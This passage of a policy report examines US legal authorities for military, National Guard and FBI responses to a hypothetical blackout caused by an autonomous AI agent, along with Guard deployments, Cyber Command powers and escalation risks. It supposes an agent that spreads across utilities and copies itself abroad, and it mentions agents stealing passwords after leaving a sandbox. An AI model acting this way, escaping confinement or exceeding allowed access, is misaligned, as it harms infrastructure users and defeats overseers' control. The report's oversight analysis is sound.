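| Removing malicious software with consent | Lawful | Settled for the repair, argued for gathering evidence |
| Seizing servers for the FBI | Unlawful | Settled |
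| Ordering a data centre to shut down | Unlawful | Settled for an ordinary order, argued for emergency powers |
| Tracing a suspect | Depends on the purpose | Argued |

Giving the electricity company advice does not compel it to act. Removing software with the owner's consent is also technical work, but the electricity company's consent does not cover the cloud provider's machines.

What the military team finds raises a harder legal question, because engineers need a copy of the AI agent to learn how it got in, and the FBI wants the same copy as evidence. If the team makes the copy for the repair and the FBI later asks for it, the law on sharing information probably allows the team to hand it over. If an FBI agent sits beside the technicians and tells them what to collect, a defence lawyer would call that direct active use of military investigators. The simplest precaution is to have a civilian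 make the copies.

Seizing the servers is police work, and the FBI would need a warrant unless the provider consented or an emergency excused the lack of one. Military experts could advise the bureau on which machines to take and how to disconnect them without losing data.

Ordering a data centre to shut down is clearly a use of compulsory power, so troops cannot do it under ordinary law. A civilian official would also need legal authority, because the Posse Comitatus Act restricts soldiers without giving anyone else new powers. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills without authority from Congress. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close some communications facilities in a war or under threat of one, but it is debatable whether this covers a modern data centre. Asking the provider to shut down would be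 quicker and might well be enough.

Tracing a suspect is the least certain of the five. Cyber Command can follow an intruder that threatens military networks and may pass what it learns to the FBI. If the FBI asks it to find out which American rented the account, however, the military is doing police work. The Dreyer case suggests that judges may object, particularly if the search covers many people with no military connection. Surveillance law adds further limits. The Act probably does not apply abroad, but a military team might not know which country a suspect is in until it has finished looking.

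### Whether to loosen the Act for computer networks

People who want to loosen the Act can point out that a technician at a keyboard is less likely to hurt or frighten anyone than a soldier with a rifle. They can also point out that defending a network and investigating a crime often involve the same steps. The legal test is whether troops are executing the law or serving a military purpose, and that can be impossible to tell before anyone knows the cause of an incident. Commanders who fear getting this wrong may withhold help that is legal. *U.S. Military and Civil Infrastructure Protection*, an article hosted by Stanford University, explains the Act's boundaries so that commanders will feel free to use the discretion they already have.

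But the Act already allows most of what the utility needs. It mainly stops troops from forcing people to do things, which is the job of the FBI and the courts. If CISA has too few technicians, Congress could pay for more without giving soldiers police powers.

Military and civilian teams can also misunderstand each other. During the 1992 Los Angeles riots, two police officers went to a house with seven Marines. Someone inside fired a shotgun through the door, and an officer shouted, "Cover me." He wanted the Marines to raise their weapons and be ready, but they had been trained to take the words as a call for suppressing fire, and they shot more than 200 bullets into the house. Nobody died. In a control room, a military technician might take "isolate the substation" to mean cutting its internet connection, while a utility engineer might take it to mean cutting its power.

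Abuses on a network would also be harder to notice. People in Los Angeles could see and photograph the troops, and California used evidence of what they did to win its trial. But almost nobody would see a military team reading customer records. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over the Army's surveillance of civilians because the people suing had not shown a specific injury. Victims of secret network monitoring could easily have the same problem.

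Some reformers would instead tighten the law. Nunn wants Congress to close the Posse Comitatus Act's loopholes. In *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, McCord (2026) proposes replacing the scattered statutes with a single one that has enforceable limits and court review.

The case for a general cyber exception is weak, but Congress could usefully clarify what evidence the military may share with the FBI. It could specify that a military team repairing a network with the owner's consent may give the FBI a copy of the malicious software and the records of what it did, but may not search for anything else at the bureau's request. For faster-moving disasters, Congress could follow the law on weapons of mass destruction, which requires two officials to agree that civilians cannot cope and permits only a short list of actions. Because both officials work for the president,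 a cyber version would also need an expiry date and a quick way to seek a judge's review.

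## National Guard cyber units under state governors

Most of those limits do not apply when a governor deploys the National Guard. The Posse Comitatus Act covers Guard members only when they are in federal service, so a Guard cyber team working for its state can lawfully do some jobs that Cyber Command cannot. Governors have sent such teams to help respond to intrusions into public networks since at least 2018, and at least two did so in 2026.

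### How a governor calls up a team

Each state has its own law on this. Minnesota's procedure is one of the clearer ones, and the Minnesota National Guard's *Cyber Coordination Cell* (2026), a presentation to state legislators, sets it out. A city with a serious intrusion phones the state duty officer or the Guard's operations centre, and the request goes on to the governor's office. Officials then look for four things:

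- the problem is beyond local and state government, and civilian resources have run out;
- the city cannot get the help from commercial firms;
- the public has lost a service, with an immediate and substantial threat to health, safety or welfare; and
- the Guard can do the task better than any other agency.

According to the presentation, a public body on a strict fixed budget can easily meet the commercial test. An investor-owned electricity company can afford to hire specialists, so it would find the test harder to meet, at least until an AI agent had hit so many utilities that no specialists were available.

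If the governor agrees, the adjutant general, who runs the state's Guard, calls up the members. When Saint Paul asked for help in July 2025, *Emergency Executive Order 25-08* (Walz, 2025) put Guard members on state active duty and charged the cost to the state's general fund. The order covered assistance "throughout Minnesota", so the governor would not have needed a new one if the intruder had moved to another city. Governors usually declare an emergency first, but they don't always have to, as Dugas (2022) notes in *Cyberspace Multiplier*, a law article on the Guard's cyber role.

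What the team may then do depends mainly on who owns the network. State agencies can give the team access to their own systems, as can a city that asks for help. A private company has to consent, because a governor's order doesn't by itself give Guard soldiers a right to enter anyone's computers. In the power-company case, the team would need permission from both the utility and the cloud provider, just as a federal team would.

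### What changes with legal status

| Status | Who must agree | Who pays | Posse Comitatus Act | In the power-company case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | The governor | The state | Does not apply | Probably the fastest route |
| Title 32 | The governor, and the president or defence secretary | The federal government | Does not apply | Cheaper for the state, but needs a purpose that Title 32 allows |
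| Title 10 | The president | The federal government | Applies | The governor loses command of the team |

Title 32 duty is mostly for training, but some provisions allow other uses. One lets Guard members support operations at the request of the president or the defence secretary. Another lets governors request federal money for "homeland defense", which includes protecting infrastructure that the defence secretary considers critical to national security from "a threat or aggression against the United States". Dugas thinks a major cyber incident could reasonably qualify. An AI agent acting without human direction would be a harder case, since "aggression" suggests a hostile state or group, though a government lawyer could rely on "threat" instead. A governor who needed help immediately would be wiser to use state active duty and settle who pays afterwards.

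A Pentagon policy memorandum of May 2016 also gave guidance on a more limited form of help, in which Guard units advise and assist civilian bodies as a by-product of military training. It covered when states could use the Pentagon's networks, hardware and software for their own cybersecurity work. Minnesota has bought its own laptops, network sensors and forensic software for its Guard teams, so it should face fewer disputes over using federal equipment in an emergency.

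In Gilbert v. United States (1999), which Dugas cites, a federal appeals court held that whether Guard members are legally federal soldiers depends on who commands them, not on who pays them. A governor could therefore have federally paid Guard specialists help state police collect evidence from a server, if state law allowed it. The police would still need a warrant or the owner's consent, because the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches also binds state officers.

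### Colorado, Louisiana and Texas

Colorado appears to have been the first state to declare an emergency over a cyber incident. Ransomware had taken more than 2,000 of the state transport department's computers offline. Governor John Hickenlooper's declaration in March 2018 let him mobilise the Guard and spend $2 million on the response. Officials refused to pay the ransom. According to Dugas, they spent two weeks restoring systems while trying to keep the ransomware from reaching services such as traffic lights, and the Guard brought expertise and badly needed organisation.

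In July 2019, Louisiana's governor declared an emergency after ransomware hit several school districts. Guard members helped trace the source, salvage the damaged systems and open the schools on time. According to I-Connect007's *National Guard Disrupts Cyberattacks Across US*, ransomware also hit Texas school districts and agencies that year, and the Guard's top general discussed the attacks in both states with reporters in November.

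### Saint Paul

The fullest public record of a Guard cyber deployment is the City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025), which the mayor's office gave to state legislators. On 25 July 2025, security software flagged odd behaviour on a backup server at the water utility. The city hired a private response firm the next day. On 28 July the intruders tried to encrypt the city's servers, and staff shut down the whole network. The mayor asked for the Guard on 29 July.

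The team arrived within a few hours of St. Paul's formal request because the city had warned the Guard a day or two earlier that it might need help, the team's coordinator told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Why is the National Guard deployed for St. Paul cyberattack?*, 2025). The team began with 13 members, and a total of 34 served over 17 days.

They installed monitoring software on thousands of devices and helped police and fire crews regain access to the dispatch system from their vehicles. From 10 to 12 August they helped run an event in an auditorium where about 3,000 employees reset their passwords and had their devices scanned. The private firm led the forensic work for the city, and the FBI led the criminal investigation.

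Emergency calls went through without interruption, and employees got paid on time. But the criminals published some stolen files when the city refused to pay, and by 22 October the city had restored only 75% of its systems, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025). The city credits the Guard with speeding up the recovery. That is plausible, but the city's gratitude may color its assessment, and nobody can say how long the work would have taken with more contractors instead.

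### Deployments in 2026

Minnesota used the Guard again in April 2026, when ransomware hit Winona County for the second time that year. MPR News' *Walz authorizes National Guard to help Winona County respond to cyberattack* (2026) reported that the county took its systems offline but kept emergency services running. As in Saint Paul, the state put Guard members on state active duty and paid for it from the general fund.

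On 9 October 2026, a breach cut off phone and internet service for local government in North Platte and Lincoln County, Nebraska. All the county's lines went down, including the sheriff's, and the courthouse closed early, though 911 kept working. Governor Jim Pillen signed an emergency proclamation authorising the Guard's cyber team to help, while the state's civilian emergency managers coordinated the response (Topping, 2026, *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones*).

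None of these deployments was for an AI emergency or a private power company. They show that a governor can quickly get a team onto a public network and that it can do useful work under civilian direction. They are weaker evidence about incidents where nobody understands what the intruder is.

### How many units there are

The Guard had 3,900 members in 59 cyber units across nearly 40 states in early 2025, according to *Continued National Guard Integration in the Total Cyber Mission & Training* (2025) by the National Guard Association of the United States (NGAUS), which lobbies for the Guard. *Guard cyber teams key asset in cyber defense* (Soucy, 2019) reports that the Guard's top general gave almost the same headcount, more than 3,900, in November 2019. Either the force has barely grown since then or the 2025 figure is out of date.

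The units differ in size and role. Cyber protection teams, which also train for federal missions, are authorised about 39 people each. Smaller teams defend the Guard's own networks and can help civilian agencies. In 2015 every state had one of these smaller teams, ranging from one person to 23.

In 2016 the Defense Department didn't know exactly what cyber capabilities the National Guard had. GAO's *Defense Civil Support* (2016) found that the department had never built a database of the Guard's emergency skills that covered cyber, although Congress had required one a decade earlier. One existing system tracked units' readiness for federal missions, so it missed teams set up to serve their states. Another let officials query every state, but getting answers might take longer than an emergency allowed. The department replied that its existing arrangements were good enough.

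GAO has since closed the recommendation, saying that Guard officials met its intent before the 2020 elections by briefing the defence and homeland security departments on the types of cyber unit in each state. The briefing was an improvement, but the auditors had asked for a searchable list. Knowing that Ohio has a cyber protection team also doesn't tell anyone whether any of its members train language models in their civilian jobs.

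### Whether the model suits an AI incident

The Guard's best argument is that its members already know the people they will be helping. Lieutenant Colonel Brian Morgan, who coordinates Minnesota's cyber teams, said in a panel discussion reported by Route Fifty that he already had contact details in his phone for everyone who turned up in Saint Paul, from the FBI to the state's investigators. His office held more than 200 meetings and other engagements with partners in 2024 and 2025. A utility's lawyer who has met the team at an exercise will probably sign the access form sooner than one who has never heard of the team.

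Guard members also bring skills from their civilian jobs. About 90% of Minnesota's roughly 50 cyber members work full-time outside the Guard, most of them in companies or government. In a state with a large technology industry, some may know more about AI agents than anyone the military has trained. But the Minnesota Guard's list of likely scenarios covers ransomware, network monitoring, hunting for intruders and attacks on industrial equipment, not AI models. Specialised cyber training takes between seven months and two years, so a state that wants AI specialists has to find people who already have the skills.

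The same civilian jobs can make a call-up counterproductive. Saint Paul's chief information security officer, Stefanie Horvath, was also a senior Guard officer, and she stayed in her city job during the attack. That was sensible, since calling her up would have removed the person who knew the network best. If the agent in the power-company case spread from one utility to the next, a governor might find that half the state's team already worked for the companies under attack, or for the AI developer whose logs responders were waiting for.

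Much of what the Guard did in Saint Paul would still be needed in an AI emergency. If an AI agent stole passwords, as OpenAI's agents did on the way to Hugging Face, thousands of people would need new ones, and issuing them takes labour more than AI expertise. The Guard has also been practising for blackouts. Its Cyber Shield exercise in July 2026 centred on a simulated attack on electrical power and drew more than 1,000 participants from 44 states and territories, according to the New Hampshire National Guard.

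Coverage is a bigger worry, because more than ten states have no unit in the association's count and state officials would struggle to fill the gap. According to *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (Jones, 2026), state technology and security chiefs need more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and health care.

### Help from another state

A governor without a cyber team can borrow one through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which all 50 states have joined. The governor declares an emergency, and the receiving state repays the lending state. Visiting members keep their own commanders but take operational direction from the receiving state's emergency officials. The compact does not authorise visiting Guard members to do police work that the Posse Comitatus Act would forbid the Army to do. A borrowed team could therefore rebuild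 the utility's servers but should leave any seizures to local police.

The compact works less well if the agent is spreading, because a governor who expects to be hit next may refuse to lend Guard units. It also gives the governor who asks for help no power over companies in other states. If the blackout is in Nebraska, the cloud machines are in Virginia and the developer is in California, Nebraska's Guard can ask the two companies for help but cannot order them to give it. The FBI is much better placed to compel them because it can use federal warrants. The governor also has no power over a server abroad.

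The president can also take the team away from the governor by calling it into federal service. In October 2020, 35 soldiers from Minnesota's cyber protection team reported for a federal mission, according to Security Magazine's *Minnesota National Guard and other states report for federal cybersecurity mission* (2020). The team has 40 soldiers today, so a similar call-up during a national AI emergency would leave the governor with very few.

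### Proposals for change

Senators Maggie Hassan and John Cornyn proposed adding support for cybersecurity to Title 32. Their bill was left out of the defence act for fiscal 2021, and they reintroduced it, as reported in Defense Daily's *Cornyn, Hassan Reintroduce National Guard Cyber Security Bill*. Supporters said it would make Guard teams readier to respond to attacks on state agencies. The Saint Paul case partly weakens that argument, since Minnesota needed no new federal law to send its team. The bill might mainly change who pays, which matters to a poor state but could also tempt legislatures to spend less on their own security staff.

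DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for a plan to integrate reserve forces into the military's active cyber force. By October 2025, both chambers were considering a wider role for the Guard in protecting infrastructure, but they still differed significantly, according to *Congress Eyes New Cyber and Communications Powers for the National Guard* (2025).

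The National Guard Association of the United States (NGAUS) complains in *Cyber Readiness* (2026) that Guard members on Title 32 duty struggle to join federal cyber missions, and so miss out on equipment and training. In May it was asking Congress to introduce a bill that would speed up the move to federal duty under Title 10 while preserving governors' control. Those aims conflict in a national emergency, because a faster move to federal duty means a governor can lose the team sooner. The bill could address this by letting governors keep a minimum number of members while their state has its own emergency.

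A cheaper step would be to finish the inventory GAO wanted and also ask each member whether they have worked on AI systems and whether their civilian employer could spare them during an attack. States could collect the answers at the next training weekend.

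## What military cyber commands can do at home and abroad

If the president takes control of a National Guard cyber team from a governor, the team might well end up working for Cyber Command. Congress and the Pentagon built that command mainly to act against foreign opponents, so the law gives it much more freedom to operate on servers abroad than on servers in the United States.

### Three jobs

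General Joshua Rudd leads the command. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told senators in April that it has three missions, each with its own part of the force:

- **Defending military networks:** the Department of War Cyber Defense Command runs and protects the department's own computers.
- **Supporting other commands:** four headquarters, led by the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force, carry out cyber operations for commanders elsewhere, such as those in the Pacific and the Middle East.
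- **Defending the nation:** the Cyber National Mission Force works against hackers who threaten the United States, most of them abroad.

Much of the work of defending the nation happens overseas, though this job seems to fit the power-company case. In a "hunt forward" mission, a team looks for intruders on another country's networks with that country's agreement. Rudd counted more than two dozen of these missions in 2025. The teams have practice working on someone else's network with permission, which a utility would need, but their usual host is a foreign government, not a company whose customers might sue it.

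The command also supports attacks. It took part in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and President Trump suggested that a cyberattack had caused the power cuts there. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) notes that experts thought the visible physical strikes alone could explain them. The cause of that blackout is debatable even though everyone knows who ran the operation, so officials should not expect to find the cause of a domestic blackout affecting 400,000 homes quickly.

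Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Rudd told senators that his forces meet readiness standards but are too small for the threat. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary who oversees cyber policy, said in September that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have", Otto reports. A utility asking for help would be competing with commanders overseas for the same forces.

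Officials disagree about how to fix the shortage. In June a Senate committee rejected an amendment to create a separate Cyber Force under the Army (Novelly, 2026, *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues*). The Pentagon prefers a plan called CYBERCOM 2.0, which changes how it recruits, trains and keeps cyber specialists. In *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, Sutton (2026) says she has authority over the command's readiness, equipment and civilian staff but not over its operations. Operational orders go from the president through the defence secretary to Rudd.

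### One officer for Cyber Command and the NSA

Rudd also directs the NSA, as every head of Cyber Command has done since the command began in 2010. Supporters of this "dual-hat" arrangement argue that the two organisations work on overlapping targets and need someone to prevent conflicts. The NSA might want to keep monitoring a foreign server that Cyber Command wants to disable, and a single boss can settle the dispute in minutes. Rudd told senators that the arrangement lets him make decisions "at the speed of war".

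Opponents think Cyber Command and the NSA are each too large and important to share a leader, and some worry that Cyber Command's operations could expose the NSA's secret tools, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* (2026). A single dismissal can also leave both organisations without a permanent leader. After the administration fired General Timothy Haugh in April 2025, neither had one until the Senate confirmed Rudd, a special operations officer with no direct cyber experience, in March 2026.

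In an AI emergency, the arrangement could save time. If the NSA had already assessed the agent's model under the June executive order, Rudd's military staff could use that knowledge immediately. But the same officer would supply much of the intelligence on who was responsible and command the forces that might strike back, so a president would be wise to get a second assessment from someone who isn't also proposing an operation.

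The first Trump administration reportedly drew up plans to stop having one person lead both the NSA and Cyber Command. At his confirmation, Rudd promised to be objective about the question but made clear he thought the current arrangement worked. He still held both posts in September 2026, when the NSA began regrouping its staff into five "mission centers", including one for cybersecurity and one for AI. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that they should be fully working by January and that it is unclear how the change will affect relations with Cyber Command.

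### Legal authority for operations abroad

Section 394 of Title 10 directs the defence secretary to prepare for cyber operations that defend the United States and its allies, and to conduct them when properly authorised. One example it gives is a response to malicious activity by a foreign power.

When the government secretly tries to influence events abroad and does not intend to admit it, the law normally treats this as covert action, which the president must approve in a written "finding" and report to the congressional intelligence committees. "Traditional military activities" are exempt, and officials argued for years about whether hacking qualified. Chesney explains in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* that Congress settled the question in 2018, when it used part of section 394 to place secret military cyber operations within the exemption. The president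 or the defence secretary must still authorise each operation, but does not have to do so in writing.

The same 2018 defence act contains a more specific permission, section 1642. Cyber Command may take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt, defeat and deter attackers if the president and defence secretary, or their deputised alternates, determine two things:

- the government or people of the United States face "an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace; and
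- Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is responsible.

Other operations are not necessarily illegal. The executive branch's lawyers have long argued that a president needs Congress's approval only for "war", and that whether something is a war depends heavily on the danger to American troops. Because a military hacker working in Maryland faces very little danger, almost no cyber operation needs a vote on that view, although Chesney thinks one that cut off a large population's electricity for a long time might. He also points out that the reasoning is out of date, because a country can now do great damage without sending anyone within range of attack.

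The government's internal approval process is mostly secret. A classified 2018 memorandum, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, reportedly made it easier for presidents to delegate decisions to the defence secretary. Rudd told senators, without elaborating, that the administration's new Cyber Strategy for America gives his command "additional operational latitude".

Congress mostly learns of military cyber operations afterwards. Under the rules Chesney described in 2020, the defence secretary had to notify the armed services committees in writing within 48 hours of an operation meant to have effects in a foreign location where US forces were not already fighting. The committees also received quarterly briefings on offensive and significant operations, and notice within 15 days if the president delegated certain approvals to the secretary. Because these reports go to the armed services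 committees, the intelligence committees may hear less than they would about a CIA operation with the same target.

### When the source is an American company

Most of these rules assume a foreign opponent. The table applies them to an agent that nobody directed and that came from a US company's model running on US servers.

| Rule | What it assumes | Effect if the source is American |
|---|---|---|
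| Section 394 | Gives a foreign power as an example, not a condition | Arguably applies, but does not override other limits on troops at home |
| Section 1642 | One of four named states, and action on foreign networks | Does not apply |
| The president's own constitutional power | Usually a limited operation overseas | Much weaker, as President Truman found with the steel mills |
| 48-hour notice to Congress | Effects in a foreign location | Probably not required |

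The last row is odd because a cyber operation on American servers would alarm many people more than one overseas, yet the fastest reporting rule would probably not cover it. The quarterly briefing might cover it several weeks later.

If the agent had copied itself to servers abroad, the president could probably order Cyber Command to disable those copies under section 394, even though no state had sent them. The government of the country where the servers are located might see this as an attack. At home, the Posse Comitatus Act and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches would still apply.

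Cyber Command's main skill is getting into computers whose owners want to keep it out. That skill is less useful when the owners are American companies, because the cloud provider and the developer can cut off the AI agent themselves. If they refuse, the FBI can ask a judge for an order.

The hardest domestic case would be an AI agent running an open-weight model on thousands of hacked home computers without their owners' knowledge. Even then there is a civilian option. The FBI has used a court order to remove malicious software from hundreds of American routers taken over by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. Cyber Command could help by finding flaws in the agent, while the FBI removed it.

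### The proposal for a Pentagon lead

Some officers have argued that the military should not have to wait to be asked. *DoD Computer Network Operations* (Glebocki, 2008), a US Army War College student paper by a lieutenant colonel in the Air Force Reserve, argues that the Defense Department should lead whenever an attack involves infrastructure that the military depends on or seriously affects other essential infrastructure.

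Glebocki compared computer networks to airspace. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, nobody expected the Air Force to ignore a hijacked airliner because it had taken off from an American airport, and he thought responders likewise could not safely distinguish between cyber threats from inside and outside the country. The military would respond if a foreign state's cruise missile hit the New York Stock Exchange, so he thought it should also respond to a foreign cyberattack that did as much damage. He saw little sense in keeping the military in reserve until someone decided to "break the glass", because the Defense Department would often have more expertise than civilian agencies, and passing them intelligence and waiting for an answer would waste time.

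He recognised that an American attacker would be the hardest legal case, but still wanted the department to lead if the damage was serious enough. He therefore called on Congress to amend or repeal the Posse Comitatus Act, or at least add an exception for cyberspace like the one for weapons of mass destruction. Civilian authorities would still prosecute the culprits.

Because his proposal depends on how much damage an attack does and not on who is behind it, officials in an AI emergency could choose a leader in the first hour, without waiting for the developer's logs. But a rule that gave CISA the lead in every serious case would have the same advantage, and so would Directive 41, which already names lead agencies regardless of who attacked.

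The comparison with airspace is also weak. A fighter pilot can intercept an airliner without the airline's help, but a cyber team cannot repair a substation's controls without the utility's passwords, diagrams and engineers. Companies own most of what Cyber Command would have to defend, and it already relies on their goodwill for information. More than a hundred companies share information voluntarily through a programme called UNDERADVISEMENT, according to Rudd. If calling the government for help meant handing control to the military, a company's lawyers might advise it to delay the call.

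A Pentagon lead could also weaken civilian agencies over time. Glebocki wrote a decade before Congress created CISA, when it was easier to assume the gap in expertise would last. If the Pentagon took charge of every serious incident, Congress would have less reason to pay for civilian specialists, and CISA is already short of staff. The military would then have to lead because nobody else could, yet it already cannot meet the demand from its own commanders.

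The Pentagon is taking more interest in civilian infrastructure without claiming the lead. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon is shaping its next cyber strategy* reports that the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command is working on a joint task force to defend critical infrastructure. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, reports that officials have also previewed a strategy that emphasises offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. A task force could be very useful if it agreed access terms with utilities in advance and worked under CISA's priorities. But if utilities began calling it first, it could become the lead in practice without anyone deciding that it should.

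### The warning about domestic networks

Jason Healey, who helped create the first US military cyber command in 1998, and Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, worry that a president might use the military on domestic networks too readily. In *Coming Soon?* (2025), they warned that President Trump could order offensive cyber operations against people he considers domestic enemies and would face few obstacles.

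They described five possible steps, each worse than the one before. The government could search its own networks for employees who oppose the president's policies. Governors could use National Guard cyber units to track migrants and smugglers. Cyber Command could do the same on the American side of the southern border, and then anywhere within 100 miles of any US border or coast, where two-thirds of Americans live. Finally, the president could invoke the Insurrection Act and use cyber forces against protesters or political opponents.

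Existing law allows some military action at home. The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover Guard members under a governor's command, and parts of the Insurrection Act let a president deploy troops without a state's consent. Departments may monitor their own networks, and a president can rewrite the executive order that limits intelligence collection inside the country. The Supreme Court has also given presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

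Other steps are legal arguments that a court might reject. Healey and Rosenzweig acknowledged that no court had ruled on whether surveillance and privacy statutes bind troops fighting an "invasion" at home under military authority. Their 100-mile step is especially doubtful because the Supreme Court's decisions on border areas mostly concern stopping and searching vehicles, which is very different from reading a city's network traffic.

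The rest is a prediction that Trump would give such orders, his lawyers would dismiss the limits, officers would obey, and courts would act too late. The authors pointed to Haugh's dismissal as a sign of what might happen to a commander who hesitated. They also noted that the Pentagon had confirmed using cyber operations against traffickers at the southern border. Rudd told senators in April 2026 that his command helps track and disrupt the fentanyl supply chain, but did not say on which side of the border. Neither statement shows that Cyber Command has attacked domestic networks.

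Since then, the Supreme Court's order on Chicago and the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Los Angeles have suggested that judges will check a president's reasons more closely than Healey and Rosenzweig feared. But the Los Angeles ruling came late, and it concerned soldiers in plain view of the public.

An AI emergency could also give the military a good reason to enter domestic networks. Few people would object to Cyber Command hunting a dangerous AI agent through American data centres for a week. But it might keep its access after the agent was gone, so any order authorising the search should set an end date and require Cyber Command to prove to a civilian agency that it has removed its tools.

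### Military AI agents

Cyber forces are now using AI agents of their own. Cyber Command asked for $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). In its budget documents, the command says it needs the increase to respond to threats faster than people can on their own.

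The Army has given the most detailed public account. In April 2026 its cyber command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about a dozen people under a colonel, to build agents for a few jobs such as data engineering. By October the group had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, as DefenseScoop reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The agents first work in a sandbox. People check their work, retrain them, and over time let them work on the Army's part of the military network. The Army is also choosing two companies for Project Griffin, a separate effort to build a group of agents that defend its networks.

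Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the Army's cyber command, said the command treats each AI agent like a human operator with a narrow job and loosens the limits as the agent improves. He said none had strayed yet. Starting with narrow jobs and close checks is sensible, but good behaviour under tight limits is weak evidence of how an agent will behave under looser ones. OpenAI's agents also began in a sandbox. The comparison with a human operator is imperfect too, because hundreds of copies of one agent could make the same mistake at once.

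Outsiders might also tamper with the agents. Sutton warned Congress that AI models are vulnerable at every stage, from training data to deployment. If a military agent attacked a civilian network, investigators would have to consider the same explanations as in the power-company case, including a malfunction and a secret takeover of the agent by a foreign state.

Investigators would also have to get the evidence from the organisation that ran the agent. The defence secretary manages the response on the military's own network, so if the agent ran there, the department would be investigating its own software. It would have good reason to blame a foreign attacker, and it could classify the logs. An AI developer has a similar interest in blaming someone else, but it has no power to classify its records.

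The conflict could arise even if the misbehaving agent belonged to someone else. Suppose the agent in the power-company case used the same commercial model as the military's network defenders. The safest response might be to withdraw the model everywhere until engineers understood the fault, but that could leave military networks with fewer defenders during a possible attack. A general leading the response would have to weigh the risk to other utilities against the needs of his own command. The utilities would have reason to doubt his choice, even if it was the right one.

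The military's experience with agents is still a good reason to involve it, because people who run them every day will recognise some failures sooner than a civilian responder would. But if Cyber Command sent its own agents into the utility's network to find the intruder, they would leave traces that investigators might struggle to distinguish from the intruder's. The utility should insist on a separate, labelled record of everything the military's agents do and keep a copy itself. If a military agent might have caused the incident, CISA or the FBI should receive the complete logs before the command decides what to classify, and people outside the command should decide when the agents can be used again.

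## How blaming the wrong state can escalate a crisis

A wrong attribution does the most harm when a government acts on it. In the power-company case, the United States could put its forces on alert against a rival state that had nothing to do with the blackout, even though neither government wanted a confrontation.

### From a blackout to a confrontation

Suppose the agent was acting on its own. In the first hours, investigators have a network trace leading to servers in the rival state, but they don't yet have the developer's logs. The trace is accurate, but it is a mistake to assume that the server's location identifies the attacker. Escalation is easiest to stop at this point. Whoever briefs the president can report where the traffic came from, list the explanations still open and say when the logs are due.

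A military lead makes that mistake harder to catch. Officers plan against opponents, so a military briefing is likely to cover what the opponent wants and what it might do next. Those questions are sensible if there is an opponent, but answering them won't show whether one exists. A civilian lead could make the same mistake, since the FBI also looks for culprits. Either would benefit from giving one analyst all the evidence and the job of arguing that the blackout was an accident.

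The president might then put forces on alert as a precaution. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) warned that weapon systems on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and even respond automatically. At the time, nuclear command systems in the United States and China still required a human decision, but some shipboard defences did not. The president can reduce this risk by starting with measures that threaten nobody and leaving ships and aircraft where they are.

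The rival's leaders know they did not order the blackout, so they may suspect that Washington is accusing them because it wants a pretext. Their network defenders may also find American intruders looking for signs of a second attack. Spying on a network and preparing to sabotage it can look the same to the defender, which is one of the risks that *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines for a crisis between the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) was especially worried about the systems that warn of missile launches, because a state that finds spyware in them may conclude that someone is about to disable them.

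A military that fears missing a real attack more than it fears a false alarm would be quicker to conclude that it is under attack. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that researchers worried mainly about missed detections. That is evidence about researchers, not the officers who would give the orders. Still, American cyber teams would be wise to stay out of nuclear command and early-warning networks, and the president could tell the rival government what US forces are doing and why.

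By this stage, neither side has much reason to believe the other's denials. The rival would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty, and the United States would call its alert defensive even if it were planning to strike. Each side needs evidence that would be hard to fake. The rival could hand over copies of the servers' disks, and the United States could share the agent's commands. But if the American case rests on a secret intercept, the rival cannot rebut it.

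A "catalytic" war is one that a third party provokes between two others. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* argues that AI will make it easier for less sophisticated groups to start one, especially by spreading false information. An AI agent that no one is directing could also provoke such a war by accident.

### False alarms

In February 1998, intruders broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. The investigation, called Solar Sunrise, took about three weeks to trace the intrusions to two teenagers in California, whose homes the FBI searched on 25 February, and then to a young Israeli who had been coaching them.

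Solar Sunrise is the historical case closest to an AI incident. The intruders seemed skilled, their traffic came from a suspicious place, and the timing gave an enemy a motive. Officials had weeks to find out who was responsible because the break-ins did not cut off anyone's electricity, and they settled the question by searching the intruders' homes. But if an AI agent had acted on its own, investigators would have no intruder's home to search and would need the developer to come forward.

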